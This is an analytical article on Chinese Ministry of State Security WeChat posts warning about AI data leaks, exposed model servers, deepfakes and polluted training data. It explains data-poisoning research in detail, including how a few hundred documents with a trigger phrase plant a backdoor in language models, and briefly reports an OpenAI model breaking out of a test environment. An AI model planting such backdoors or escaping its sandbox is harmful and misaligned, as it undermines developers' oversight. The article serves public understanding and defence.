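# WeChat warnings about AI tools from China's Ministry of State Security, 2024–2025

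## The ministry, its WeChat account and its first warnings about AI

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian agency for foreign intelligence, counter-espionage and political security, which in official usage means above all the security of Communist Party rule. Since the summer of 2023 the ministry has published articles on WeChat, a messaging and publishing platform owned by the Chinese company Tencent. In several posts about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024 and 2025, it warned that AI tools leak sensitive data, that foreign spies can exploit the leaks, and that false or planted material can corrupt the data used to train AI models.

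Press accounts of these posts often merge three claims: that foreign AI tools such as ChatGPT collect their users' data, that any AI tool, Chinese or foreign, may leak data that foreigners then obtain, and that foreigners use AI against China. Each claim needs different evidence, since proof that a chatbot exposed its users' names, for instance, does not show that a foreign government used a chatbot to attack China.

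### What the ministry does

Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, traces the ministry to 1983, when the leadership merged the counter-intelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department. Greitens, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that one motive was fear of foreign infiltration as China opened its economy. The ministry began as a mainly domestic service and remains one. Abroad, its officers run human sources and cyber-operations. At home, they hunt for spies, watch foreign nationals and people from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and monitor dissidents and religious and ethnic minorities, perhaps because Chinese leaders believe outsiders support such groups.

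Nobody outside the ministry knows how large it is. Greitens cites the historian Calder Walton, who put its staff at 800,000 based on an anonymous FBI official's account, and notes that others estimate 600,000. The ministry warns Chinese citizens about foreign data theft, but American agencies have repeatedly attributed sophisticated hacking to groups tied to it. Analysts also suspect it is linked to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American authorities announced in 2024 had breached large American telecommunications companies.

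The ministry's legal powers grew shortly before it began addressing the public. In April 2023, China's legislature revised the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, with effect from 1 July. Article 4 of the revised law (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反间谍法*, 2023, in Chinese) extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to "documents, data, materials and items" that bear on national security and interests. The article applies to foreign companies and private individuals, as well as spy agencies, that steal or buy such material, and to Chinese citizens who collude with them. It also covers cyberattacks on state bodies, on organisations that hold secrets and on critical information infrastructure. The revision also widened the state security agencies' investigative powers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China needs to ‘proactively defend’ against spies,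 state security minister says*.

The word "data" is broad, which matters for the later warnings about AI. A company's shipping records or a laboratory's measurements may not be state secrets, but officials can treat their loss to a foreigner as a counter-espionage matter if they judge that it threatens national security.

### Why a secretive agency opened a WeChat account

Article 2 of the law requires counter-espionage work to combine specialist work with the "mass line", the party's term for relying on ordinary people. The WeChat account applies that principle. In May 2023 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the party's Central National Security Commission that public education about security was important, and the commission approved a document on the subject. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had been a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s. As early as 2018, when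 he held a post overseeing the police and courts, Chen had called for new methods in official propaganda, including social media.

The ministry opened its account on 31 July 2023 and published its first post the next day, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown* (2023), though Greitens dates the post to 31 July. "The entire society must mobilize against espionage!" the ministry wrote. It argued that professional spy-catchers could not do the work alone because espionage is so well hidden. It also wanted a system that would make mass participation "normal" and reward people who came forward, according to the Inquirer's *China wants to mobilize entire nation in counter-espionage* (2023), a Reuters report.

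Two more posts followed within days. In one, the ministry insisted that punishing espionage and protecting human rights were equally important. In the other, it explained how and where to report a suspected spy, which the revised law makes a duty as well as a right, as Global Times noted in *Chinese Ministry of State Security unveils channel to report espionage activities* (2023). Global Times is an English-language paper in the party's press group, and much of what foreigners know about the posts comes from its summaries.

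China had run campaigns of this kind before. CNN (2023) described a comic-strip poster that went up all over Beijing in 2016, in which a red-haired foreigner named David, posing as a visiting scholar, courts a young civil servant until she hands him internal documents. China has also held a National Security Education Day every 15 April since 2016. In 2023 the ministry gained its own channel, which let it reach the public every day and comment on the news. In a post that December, it described the account as a platform for promoting Xi's thinking on law and national security. Political education was thus part of the account's declared purpose from the start, so its AI posts are not neutral technical advisories.

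### How a post is built and how it spreads

In most of its posts about espionage, the ministry names a threat, tells the story of someone who encountered it, gives advice, and ends by asking readers to report anything suspicious to the hotline 12339 or its website. In one example from October 2025, the storyteller was a young presenter whom the ministry had created with AI, dressed in its uniform and called Agent 012339. The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, wrote about him in a piece that the Hoover Institution lists under 20 October 2025.

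The agent's subject was an employee of a large company, identified by the ministry only as "Dong", who was bitter about his performance reviews. Using a VPN, software that can bypass China's blocks on foreign sites, he sent foreign authorities details of export cargoes, shipping routes and the value of transactions. Foreign parties then intercepted the company's vessels and imposed sanctions, causing what the ministry called "major economic losses". People with access to "core information" were told they must stay vigilant. According to the China Media Project, Chinese law deliberately leaves that term undefined so that officials can interpret it as they like. The group also points out that the agent's badge number is the hotline's number.

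The ministry did not name the company, and the China Media Project's account does not identify the country, ship or court. AI played no part in what Dong did. The ministry used it for the presenter, which shows that it does not object to the technology as such.

Many of the stories pair a bad citizen with a good one to show readers that it pays to come forward. In an August 2025 post about academic exchanges, a researcher surnamed Zhang took paid consulting work from a foreign spy, sold him classified data and was arrested. In the same post, a Mr Liu was asked for ever more detail about an urban area where he had been photographing wildlife. He rang the hotline and received a reward. Global Times reported in *MSS reveals case of Chinese self-media blogger* (2024) that a foreign agency pressured a video blogger surnamed Li to spy for it, but Li escaped punishment by reporting the matter.

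State media do much of the distribution. Global Times often publishes an English summary within hours, and the state news agency Xinhua and the newspaper China Daily carry others. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences also reposted a spy case from August 2023, and a Chinese news site reprinted a bilingual post defending the Counter-Espionage Law, crediting the WeChat account. A warning can therefore reach people who have never opened the account, though the versions they see may be shorter than the original and all come from the same source.

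### The AI warnings of 2023

The ministry warned about data security before it warned about AI. On 16 August 2023, about two weeks after its WeChat account opened, it issued a statement on "persistent and covert" risks to data, which Xinhua reported in *Ministry urges vigilance on data security* (2023). The statement, which did not mention AI, responded to a cyberattack on an earthquake monitoring centre in Wuhan, where investigators said they had found malicious software with traits typical of foreign intelligence agencies.

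The ministry's warnings about AI began with Chen Yixin's article of late September 2023 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen's main worry was still conventional hacking. "Our biggest hidden risk", he wrote, was that critical information infrastructure could be open to attack, which he said could halt transport, disrupt financial markets and cut power. Liu Zhen's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* also lists data leaks, disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what a population believes. According to The Register, Chen expected AI to make "political rumors and harmful information" easier to produce, and conceded that foreigners still controlled core technologies, including advanced AI. He was therefore uneasy both about the harm opponents might do with AI and about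 China's dependence on others for the best of it. He returned to AI in April 2026, in a wide-ranging article on security risks that discussed its effect on war, among other things (Trivium China, 2026).

The ministry posted its first notable AI warning on its WeChat account on 16 November 2023. The law firm Akin translates the title as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence" in *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The ministry wrote that the rapid spread of AI such as ChatGPT "may fundamentally change the existing national security landscape in the near future", in the translation Vanessa Cai gives in *China’s spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. She reports that the main risks on the ministry's list were data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation, and that the list also included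 effects on the economy and the armed forces.

Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023) gives more of the ministry's reasoning. AI could help thieves gather large volumes of sensitive information and help hackers launch covert attacks on chosen targets at any time. Because it replaces some human labour, it could also disrupt the economy, society and even politics. The ministry defined "data poisoning" as adding malicious data to an AI system's training data so that the system malfunctions, and gave the example of an intelligent car that crashes as a result. It also cited autonomous weapons, which could find targets by themselves and hide who had sent them.

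ChatGPT appears here as the best-known example of fast progress. Neither newspaper's account says that the ministry accused OpenAI, the American company behind it, of collecting Chinese users' data, and Global Times mentions no actual incident and names no culprit. Nearly all of the warnings are about what could happen. The proposed remedies were mild: clearer laws, better protection of privacy, more care by companies, and international exchange and technical cooperation. The date may partly explain the mildness, since Xi Jinping and the American president Joe Biden had met in San Francisco the day before and, according to the Chinese statement, agreed to cooperate on governing AI.

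The ministry returned to the subject in at least five posts over the next two years:

- 15 October 2024: data leaks and other risks of everyday AI tools, as Global Times reported in *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024).
- Late March 2025: poorly protected private AI servers, the subject of MLex's *China urges stronger security for AI models* (2025).
- 16 July 2025: AI as a "hidden weapon", including deepfakes (realistic but false video, audio or images), in the words of Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025).
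- 5 August 2025: polluted training data, as described the next day by Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*.
- 26 December 2025: foreign use of deepfakes against China, according to Singh (2025), in *China Issues Warning Over Foreign AI Deepfakes Targeting National Security*.

Two of these dates are less certain than the others. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported the March post on 1 April without saying when it was published, but the OECD's *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (2025) lists articles that Chinese outlets ran about the same warning on 26 March. The December date depends on Singh's brief report for a technology site, which puts the warning on the Friday before 28 December.

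### How analysts read the account

Martin Purbrick (2025) argues in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* that the ministry's posts are meant both to teach people about real security threats and to make them distrust foreigners, especially Westerners and Americans. His evidence includes the range of dangers in the 269 posts he counted, among them part-time jobs that turn out to be military espionage, card games with politically unacceptable maps, and smart televisions that show illegal foreign broadcasts. He argues that presenting every contact with a foreigner as a possible trap creates paranoia, and that the sensational style is intended to have this effect.

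In a note, however, Purbrick calls the paranoia "warranted" and points out that the CIA released two polished recruitment videos aimed at Chinese nationals on 1 May 2025. Other countries' security services had also started using social media in recent years, and Purbrick thinks the ministry is copying them to look more professional and less like an opaque organisation that people fear. On this reading, the account's existence is fairly ordinary, but its tone and the suspicion it spreads deserve attention.

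Greitens is more interested in what the account reveals about the ministry's standing. She writes that the ministry once rarely appeared in the media and has become much more visible under Xi, apparently because its political influence has grown. In March 2024, while Premier Li Qiang was assuring foreign executives at a forum in Beijing that China was open for business, the ministry posted a warning about spies working under cover of foreign consultancies. Greitens writes that either the economic and security officials had failed to coordinate or the ministry was willing to contradict the government's message in public.

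However, visibility alone is weak evidence of power, and Greitens notes that the account has helped make the ministry look powerful to outsiders who have little other information. She has better evidence in the promotion of officials with a state security background and in the 2016–17 reforms that removed local security bureaus from provincial governments' control. Neither she nor Purbrick examines the AI posts, but both readings are relevant to them. A ministry that wants to alarm people and widen its own role has reasons to find a national security angle in any popular technology, whether or not the technical risk is real.

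Outsiders can seldom check the ministry's cases. It usually gives a surname or a nickname, leaves out the employer and the date, and cites no court record. In a typical case, an employee was caught in a "honey trap" and blackmailed with intimate photographs into handing over official documents. He was sentenced to five years in prison, according to the ministry's account in a report carried by SpaceWar. The ministry is often just as vague about the foreign parties it accuses. In a post of 30 July 2025 on shared power banks, it blamed "foreign espionage agencies or ill-intentioned actors" without naming any, as MLex noted in *China's intelligence agency cites foreign threats in power bank, AI ecosystems* (2025).

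The ministry's spy cases are hard to verify independently, even when they are unusually detailed. The Ministry of State Security's *重案公布！抓获美国间谍！与 CIA 有关！* (2023), which the Academy of Sciences institute reposted, describes a male suspect surnamed Zeng, born in July 1971, who worked for a military-industrial group. The ministry wrote that a CIA officer at the American embassy in Italy had recruited him while he was studying there, and it gave the officer's name in Chinese characters. It withheld Zeng's full name, his employer and the dates of the meetings, and said that prosecutors now had the file. A counter-espionage service has obvious reasons to withhold details, and the omissions don't mean that the ministry invented the case. But a journalist who wanted to confirm it would have no starting point other than the ministry.

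## Data leaks, deepfakes and foreign spies: four posts from October 2024 to December 2025

### October 2024: what a chatbot can give away

The ministry began its post of 15 October 2024 by saying that AI tools that write text or hold conversations can collect and store personal information. Online chatbots send what users type to the developer's servers, where the company may keep it. Hackers or dishonest employees can then read it.

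According to Global Times, the ministry added that AI could work out sensitive information from data about people in confidential jobs, and that this could threaten national security if foreign intelligence agencies collected or stole the data. The newspaper gives no example, but a hypothetical one shows how this could work. Suppose a shipyard engineer asks a chatbot in March how titanium welds hold up in cold salt water. In April she has it polish a complaint about a hotel in a small port. In May she asks for ideas for her daughter's birthday, which she will miss because she will be back at that hotel for most of September. None of these messages contains a secret, but someone who had all of them and the name on her account could guess that her employer will test a deep-diving vessel from that port in September.

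To use this, a spy would have to obtain the records and then pick her out from millions of other users. AI makes the second task easier because a language model can read chats in bulk and flag those that seem to come from people in military industry. The model may still guess wrong, for example if the yard is only repairing a ferry. The danger does not depend entirely on who made the chatbot. A Chinese company would store the same messages, and a foreign intelligence service could steal them. A foreign company, however, might also have to hand them over under its own country's laws.

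The ministry also warned that day that hackers could take over smart-home devices and internet-connected cars to record conversations and travel routes. It said criminals could use AI to commit fraud and spread rumours, and "foreign hostile forces" might exploit recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, to influence Chinese internet users' beliefs. In Global Times' English version, the ministry qualified nearly all of these warnings with "can", "could" or "may".

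The ministry did not hedge its claim about phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. It wrote that foreign intelligence agencies "have been using AI technology" to phish Chinese enterprises and institutions that hold core secrets. The Global Times article names no agency, target or date, and does not explain how investigators knew that AI had written the messages. A competent person could equally write a fluent, well-targeted phishing message. The only outside expert in the article, Li Wei, works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign scholars generally regard as part of the ministry, so he doesn't provide independent support.

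Most of the October post therefore concerns careless use of any AI tool, Chinese or foreign. In the phishing passage, the ministry accuses foreigners of using AI against China. Global Times mentions no foreign product that readers should avoid.

### March 2025: where "nearly 90 percent" came from

One way to address the October warning is private deployment, or running an AI model on an organisation's own servers instead of using the developer's online service. Private deployment became popular in China after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download R1 for free, and local governments, banks, hospitals and more than 20 large state-owned companies were soon connecting their systems to DeepSeek's models.

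In March the ministry warned that many of these private servers were open to strangers. Press coverage reported that nearly 90 percent of privately deployed servers in China lacked adequate protection, often because their passwords were weak or missing. MLex confirms that this figure came from the ministry.

The number almost certainly comes from Qi-Anxin (奇安信, 2025), a Beijing cybersecurity company that had published a figure of 88.9 percent in its in-house magazine a month earlier. The wording also suggests this, because Qi-Anxin described the servers as "running naked" (裸奔) on the internet, and Chinese news sites used the same expression in their headlines about the warning on 26 March.

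Qi-Anxin's scanning platform, Hunter (鹰图), searches the internet for devices and programs that respond to outside connections. The company used it to look for servers running Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own machine, and found 8,971, of which 6,449 were active. Of the active servers, 88.9 percent, or about 5,730, were "naked", meaning that anybody could use the models on them without logging in.

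The ministry's claim is much broader than this. Qi-Anxin counted only Ollama servers that a scan could reach from the internet, so a hospital that keeps its model behind a firewall would not be counted. The share of unprotected machines among all private AI servers is therefore unknown and almost certainly lower than 88.9 percent. The article also does not give the number of servers in China. In the same issue, Qi-Anxin's own editor had already applied the 88.9 percent figure to privately deployed models in general.

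Qi-Anxin also sells the services its experts recommended: full security assessments of organisations' models, followed by access controls and other defences. Elsewhere in the issue, the company announced a contract worth more than 12 million yuan with a power-grid operator and reported that 12 of its forensic products had again made the shortlist for police procurement. Its commercial interest is no reason to reject the count, which anyone with a similar scanner could repeat. But the broader wording calls for caution, because saying "almost all private AI is unprotected" helps sell more security products than saying "several thousand Ollama servers have no login".

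It is less clear how much harm followed. The OECD's automated incident monitor classed the March warning as a "hazard" because nobody had reported actual damage. Qi-Anxin, however, said that attackers had used automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and steal their computing power, and that some of the servers had crashed. The company did not connect these attacks with espionage.

Of the four posts, this one has the least to do with foreigners. The model that set off the rush was Chinese, and the people at fault were Chinese administrators who had left their servers open.

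### July 2025: an old bug and some unnamed videos

In its post of 16 July 2025, the ministry cited "public reports" that a fault in an open-source library, freely available code that programmers build into their own software, had let some users of a foreign AI model see the chat titles of other active users. In some cases they could also see names and payment addresses.

The details fit a ChatGPT fault of March 2023. OpenAI took the service offline on 20 March and published an explanation four days later, blaming a bug in redis-py, a library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored user data quickly. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the system could deliver the leftover answer to somebody else. As a result, some people saw the titles of strangers' chats. OpenAI also found that the bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour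 period. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers.

The ministry did not name the product or give the date, so the identification is an inference, though a strong one. If it is right, the main example in a July 2025 warning was an accidental leak more than two years earlier, from a service that OpenAI does not offer in mainland China. According to Global Times, the ministry argued that foreign intelligence agencies could use such data for "recruitment, subversion, or infiltration". That is conceivable, since a chat title about gambling debts next to a real name and address would interest a recruiter. But the ministry cited no agency that had obtained the data or tried to.

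In a more recent Chinese case, researchers at the security company Wiz discovered in late January 2025 that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to the internet. Qi-Anxin's magazine put the exposure at more than a million sensitive records, including users' prompts and the digital keys that let software connect to the service. DeepSeek took the database offline after Wiz alerted it. Global Times' summary of the July post mentions no Chinese case of this kind, so a reader could easily conclude that only foreign products leak data.

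The ministry then wrote that the national security authorities had uncovered cases in which hostile foreign forces used deepfakes to mislead the Chinese public and stir up panic. In Global Times' account, the ministry does not describe any specific video or say where one appeared, who made it, or how many people watched it.

Secrecy may explain some of these gaps, but a fake video that has already circulated in public is hardly secret. The Chinese police have released much more about an ordinary criminal case. In September 2024 a recording spread online in which a Mr Lu, who worked in livestream sales, seemed to insult his own company while drunk. Police in Hefei announced that it was fake and that a 25-year-old man surnamed Wang had written the script and generated the voice with an AI tool on 16 September. They had found evidence on his computer and phone, and official laboratories had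 examined the recording. Qi-Anxin's magazine also names the voice-cloning service. An outsider can look up both the recording and the service and judge whether the police account makes sense, which nobody can do with the ministry's deepfakes.

The ministry also wrote that "certain Western countries" and other foreign actors ran large numbers of social media accounts to inflame arguments about issues such as gender and labour disputes. Governments do run such campaigns, but the ministry didn't identify any account, platform or country. According to Global Times' summary, it also didn't claim that the accounts used AI. Even if true, the passage would be weak evidence about AI, because people can post in bulk without it.

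The minister, Chen Yixin, was still making the general accusation more than a year later. In *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Martin (2026) quotes him as writing that "various hostile forces" use generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in large quantities. Chen named two American models in the same article, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China.

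In the July post, the ministry uses the bug to warn about a foreign tool and accuses foreign adversaries in the passages on deepfakes and coordinated accounts. A bug of that kind could occur in any online service, Chinese or foreign.

### December 2025: files without a password

Singh's short article is still the best evidence for the post of 26 December 2025, but it should be read with caution. Singh quotes the ministry at some length, but at one point attributes its bulletin to "the foreign ministry". She also writes that "its employees" caused the leak, which would mean that the Ministry of State Security had exposed its own files. The ministry more probably meant staff at another organisation, which it did not name.

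In outline, employees used open-source AI software without proper security, and somebody at foreign IP addresses was able to open and download sensitive material without needing a password. An IP address is the number that identifies a device or network on the internet. Such a leak requires no sophisticated attack, as the usual sequence of events shows:

1. An employee installs an open-source framework, which is free software for running an AI model, on an office computer. To make the model useful, he connects it to a folder of work documents.
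2. The framework waits for requests. Some programs, Ollama among them, normally accept requests only from the machine they run on, so he changes a setting to let his colleagues in.
3. The new setting accepts requests from any address. If the computer is also reachable from the internet, because of a misconfigured firewall for example, strangers can now connect as easily as colleagues.
4. Automated scanners, which constantly try addresses across the whole internet, find the open program.
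5. A visitor sends an ordinary request. The software has no password to ask for, so it answers.

The first step matters most for secrecy. A stranger who finds an open model server can use its computing power for free and perhaps delete the model, but can get documents only if someone has connected them to the server or stored them on the same machine. Not all of the 5,730 open servers that Qi-Anxin counted, therefore, were necessarily leaking confidential files.

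Some developers leave out the login on purpose. Ray, a framework for spreading AI work across many machines, accepts commands over the network without one. The security firm Bishop Fox reported this as a critical flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, replied that it was not a flaw, since users were supposed to run Ray inside a protected network. Many did not, and Qi-Anxin's magazine reports that attackers exploited the gap for seven months, breaking into thousands of servers and installing software to mine cryptocurrency.

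That case also shows why a foreign IP address does not identify a spy. The attackers could have copied company data, but they also used at least some of the machines to make money. An address can be traced to the network of the last computer in a connection, but provides little information about the person behind it. A criminal in China can rent a server in Singapore, and an employee using a VPN, like the man the ministry called Dong, appears to be abroad while sitting at his desk. Hackers also use botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. When two botnets attacked DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, the owners of the machines sending the traffic probably did not know.

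In January 2025 China's internet emergency centre, CNCERT, accused the United States of stealing 4.98 gigabytes of files from a materials research institute. It published some of the IP addresses used in the attack, partly masked, and called them "springboards", meaning machines the attackers had passed through. It also reported the flaw they had used to get in, the malicious software they planted and the dates of the thefts. Outsiders may still doubt that the United States was responsible, but CNCERT gave them much more evidence to examine than the word "foreign".

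In December the ministry repeated its July deepfake accusation in nearly the same terms, saying that anti-China forces abroad had made fake videos and tried to spread them in China to deceive people and cause panic. Singh's article again describes no particular video, so the second accusation adds no evidence to the first.

The ministry's advice was more useful. It told people to think before giving an AI app access to personal information, to keep sensitive work out of online AI tools, and never to enter payment passwords. It also recommended switching off data sharing and cloud backup where possible, deleting old chats from time to time and keeping antivirus software up to date. It asked people to report AI models that seemed to steal data or send it abroad. The advice is sensible for users of any chatbot and doesn't single out foreign ones.

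Yet the steps Singh lists would not have prevented the leak in the ministry's own story, because deleting chats does not protect a folder that anyone can open. The organisation needed a password on the framework or a firewall to keep strangers out. The story is also in some tension with the March warning. People who keep sensitive work out of online tools may well install their own model instead, and unless they know how to secure it, they will expose their work in a different way.

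The December post is mostly about careless use, and its accusation against foreigners repeats the earlier deepfake claim. According to these accounts, the ministry did not tell readers in any of the four posts to stop using a named foreign app. It came closer in August 2026, after an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. In an article under its Chinese name, 国家安全部 (2026), the ministry advised people not to casually use "foreign AI tools of unclear origin". That wording does not rule out foreign tools whose origin is clear.

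### OpenClaw: the same problem with more at stake

Less than three months after the December post, the ministry returned to open-source software that people install themselves. On 17 March 2026 it issued what DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks* calls its first "lobster security guidelines". "Lobster" is the nickname of OpenClaw, an AI agent, or program that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Peter Steinberger, a software entrepreneur, started the project in late 2025. CBINEWS's *OpenClaw 2.0发布* (2026) explains that OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and connects messaging apps to a model that can operate other software.

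The mistake in the December case is more dangerous with an agent. A stranger who reaches an unprotected model can ask it questions and perhaps read the files connected to it, but may also be able to give orders to an unprotected agent. That agent may hold its owner's passwords and have permission to send messages or delete files.

DIGITIMES writes that the ministry wanted to cool the excitement around OpenClaw as well as point out the security risks. CNCERT and other bodies also published a guide to using it safely, according to DoNews' *openclaw*, a running list of headlines. Baidu still launched a business version on 22 March, and Tencent's cloud division followed on 2 April. Both companies advertised built-in security controls.

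The ministry gave more specific advice about agents in a post on 17 September 2026, which state television covered in *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (王, 2026). It advised users to set firm limits on what an agent may do, to avoid casually giving it internet access or the right to edit content, and to shut it down and keep the records if it oversteps. OpenClaw's developers had already added similar safeguards in version 2.0, released on 30 August. That version keeps passwords out of the chat record and asks for fresh approval when a recurring task changes. It also has a command that checks whether the agent is exposed to the network, the kind of lapse the ministry had described in December.

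## Polluted and poisoned training data: the post of August 2025

The ministry's other AI warning of summer 2025, posted on 5 August, was about training data rather than leaks. It argued that the data AI models learn from varies greatly in quality and often contains false information, invented stories and biased opinions. Zou reports that the ministry considered this a risk to economic development and national security. The ministry's term, "data pollution", covers any bad material in the training data, however it got there. Data poisoning, which the ministry had warned about in November 2023, is data pollution done deliberately.

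The ministry warned that invented news could distort financial markets, rumours could set off a panic, and a corrupted medical model could give a patient a fatally wrong diagnosis. It pointed to China's existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information as remedies. Officials sort AI data into classes and grades under these laws, according to a Global Times report that the Vientiane Times in Laos reprinted as *China’s Ministry of Public Security warns of cyber data pollution*, a headline that names the wrong ministry. The Ministry of State Security also wanted risk assessments and a set procedure for cleaning polluted data.

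Neither of these accounts mentions a foreign culprit. An MLex headline that day referred to "foreign threats" to both power banks and AI, but the article's opening paragraph connects foreign spies only with the power banks.

### How false text changes a model's answers

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more likely next time. This happens whether or not the text is true, so training on a falsehood makes the model more likely to produce it.

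A false claim has less effect when the training data also contains many accurate sentences on the same subject, as it does for aspirin. For a rare disease, there may be almost none. In an article by Chen Jie for a state science newspaper, Liu Yanjia, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares a model trained on bad data to a student with a faulty textbook, who ends up with faulty knowledge however hard he works.

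The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's mistakes become another's training data. Suppose a chatbot invents the opening date of a bridge. A travel site publishes the date, other sites copy it, and a program collects all the copies to train the next model. The wrong date now appears forty times in that model's training data, so the model is more likely to repeat it. The ministry added that AI now produces far more content than people do. Neither Global Times nor Chen gives a source for this claim, but recursive pollution could do harm even if the claim were false.

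Nobody in the bridge example wants to damage a model, and the same is true of a real case. *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (OECD, 2025) reports that a team led by Tsinghua University found signs of gambling, adult and spam text in the Chinese training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The people who wrote that text presumably wanted customers. The OECD's monitor classed this case as a hazard, as it did the March warning about open servers.

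Developers can remove much accidental pollution with better filters. Poisoning is harder to stop because the attacker can study the filters and write text that gets past them. A poisoner can also make every document bias the model in the same direction, while accidental errors tend to vary and partly cancel out.

### Where the percentages probably came from

The ministry wrote that, according to research, harmful output rises by 11.2 percent when 0.01 percent of the training text is false, and by 7.2 percent even when only 0.001 percent is false. None of the press accounts names the study.

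The most likely source is a simulation led by researchers at New York University. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical text into The Pile, a popular collection of training data, and examined models trained on it. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write misinformation that replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one of these fields. The models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

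The team next looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that still did damage. In a passage Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, they describe replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost five dollars to generate. The same share of the two trillion tokens used to train Meta's LLaMA 2 would be 20 million tokens, or 40,000 articles, which the researchers estimated would cost under 100 dollars.

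The doses match the ministry's. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a January 2025 Ars Technica article, reports that over 10 percent of answers were wrong at a dose of 0.01 percent and over 7 percent at 0.001 percent. The ministry's figures of 11.2 and 7.2 are consistent with these results, but neither exact number appears in the paper's abstract or in these reports, so the match is an inference.

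The reports also disagree about what the percentages measure. Kowatek and TechSpot treat them as shares of all answers. But the researchers, in the sentence Tangermann quotes, wrote of a 4.8 percent "increase in harmful content" at 0.001 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also repeats that figure as an increase. The 4.8 and 7.2 percent figures may come from different training runs.

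Chinese press accounts of the ministry's post give increases throughout. The choice matters a good deal. Suppose a clean model gives 50 harmful answers in every 1,000:

| What "11.2 percent" means | Harmful answers per 1,000 after poisoning |
|---|---|
| A relative increase of 11.2 percent | about 56 |
| An increase of 11.2 percentage points | 162 |
| A share of 11.2 percent of all answers | 112 |

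Without the error rate of the model trained on clean data, readers cannot tell whether the ministry was describing a slight decline in quality or a collapse. Its two figures also show that harm does not grow in proportion to the amount of false text, since ten times as much false text raised the harm by only a little more than half.

Even an exact match would not justify a general claim about AI, because the experiment used false medical text and asked medical questions. Answers about share prices or floods might change more or less, depending on how much accurate text on those subjects was in the training data. The researchers also edited the dataset directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get articles onto the web, into a developer's collection and past the filters. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says an attacker could hide fake articles in ordinary web pages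 as invisible code.

Alber and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the poisoning. The team caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content by comparing a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. This method would hardly work for breaking news or political disputes, where no comparable database could settle the answer.

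### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Two months after the ministry's post, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave a reason to doubt that percentages are the right measure. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

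The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, where the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data, compared with 0.0035 percent for the 600-million-parameter model.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, a threshold such as 0.001 percent does not carry over from one model to another. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Poisoning 0.001 percent of them would take 148 million tokens, or roughly 296,000 articles like those the New York team used. If the British and American result holds at that scale, a few hundred documents might be enough.

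A few hundred documents of vaccine misinformation would probably not change a large model's everyday answers about vaccines, because the training data also contains a great deal of accurate writing on the subject. A made-up trigger phrase is different because it appears only in the poisoned documents.

Gibberish is also a mild form of harm, and Anthropic cautioned that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, though more training on clean text weakened the effect. They also got models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but by poisoning the data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

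*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds the larger ones significantly more susceptible to poisoning. American and allied agencies had also named poisoned data as a risk in May 2025, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025). The ministry's basic concern was sound, though its figures were more precise than the evidence allowed.

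### Scarce Chinese text and answers about Tibet

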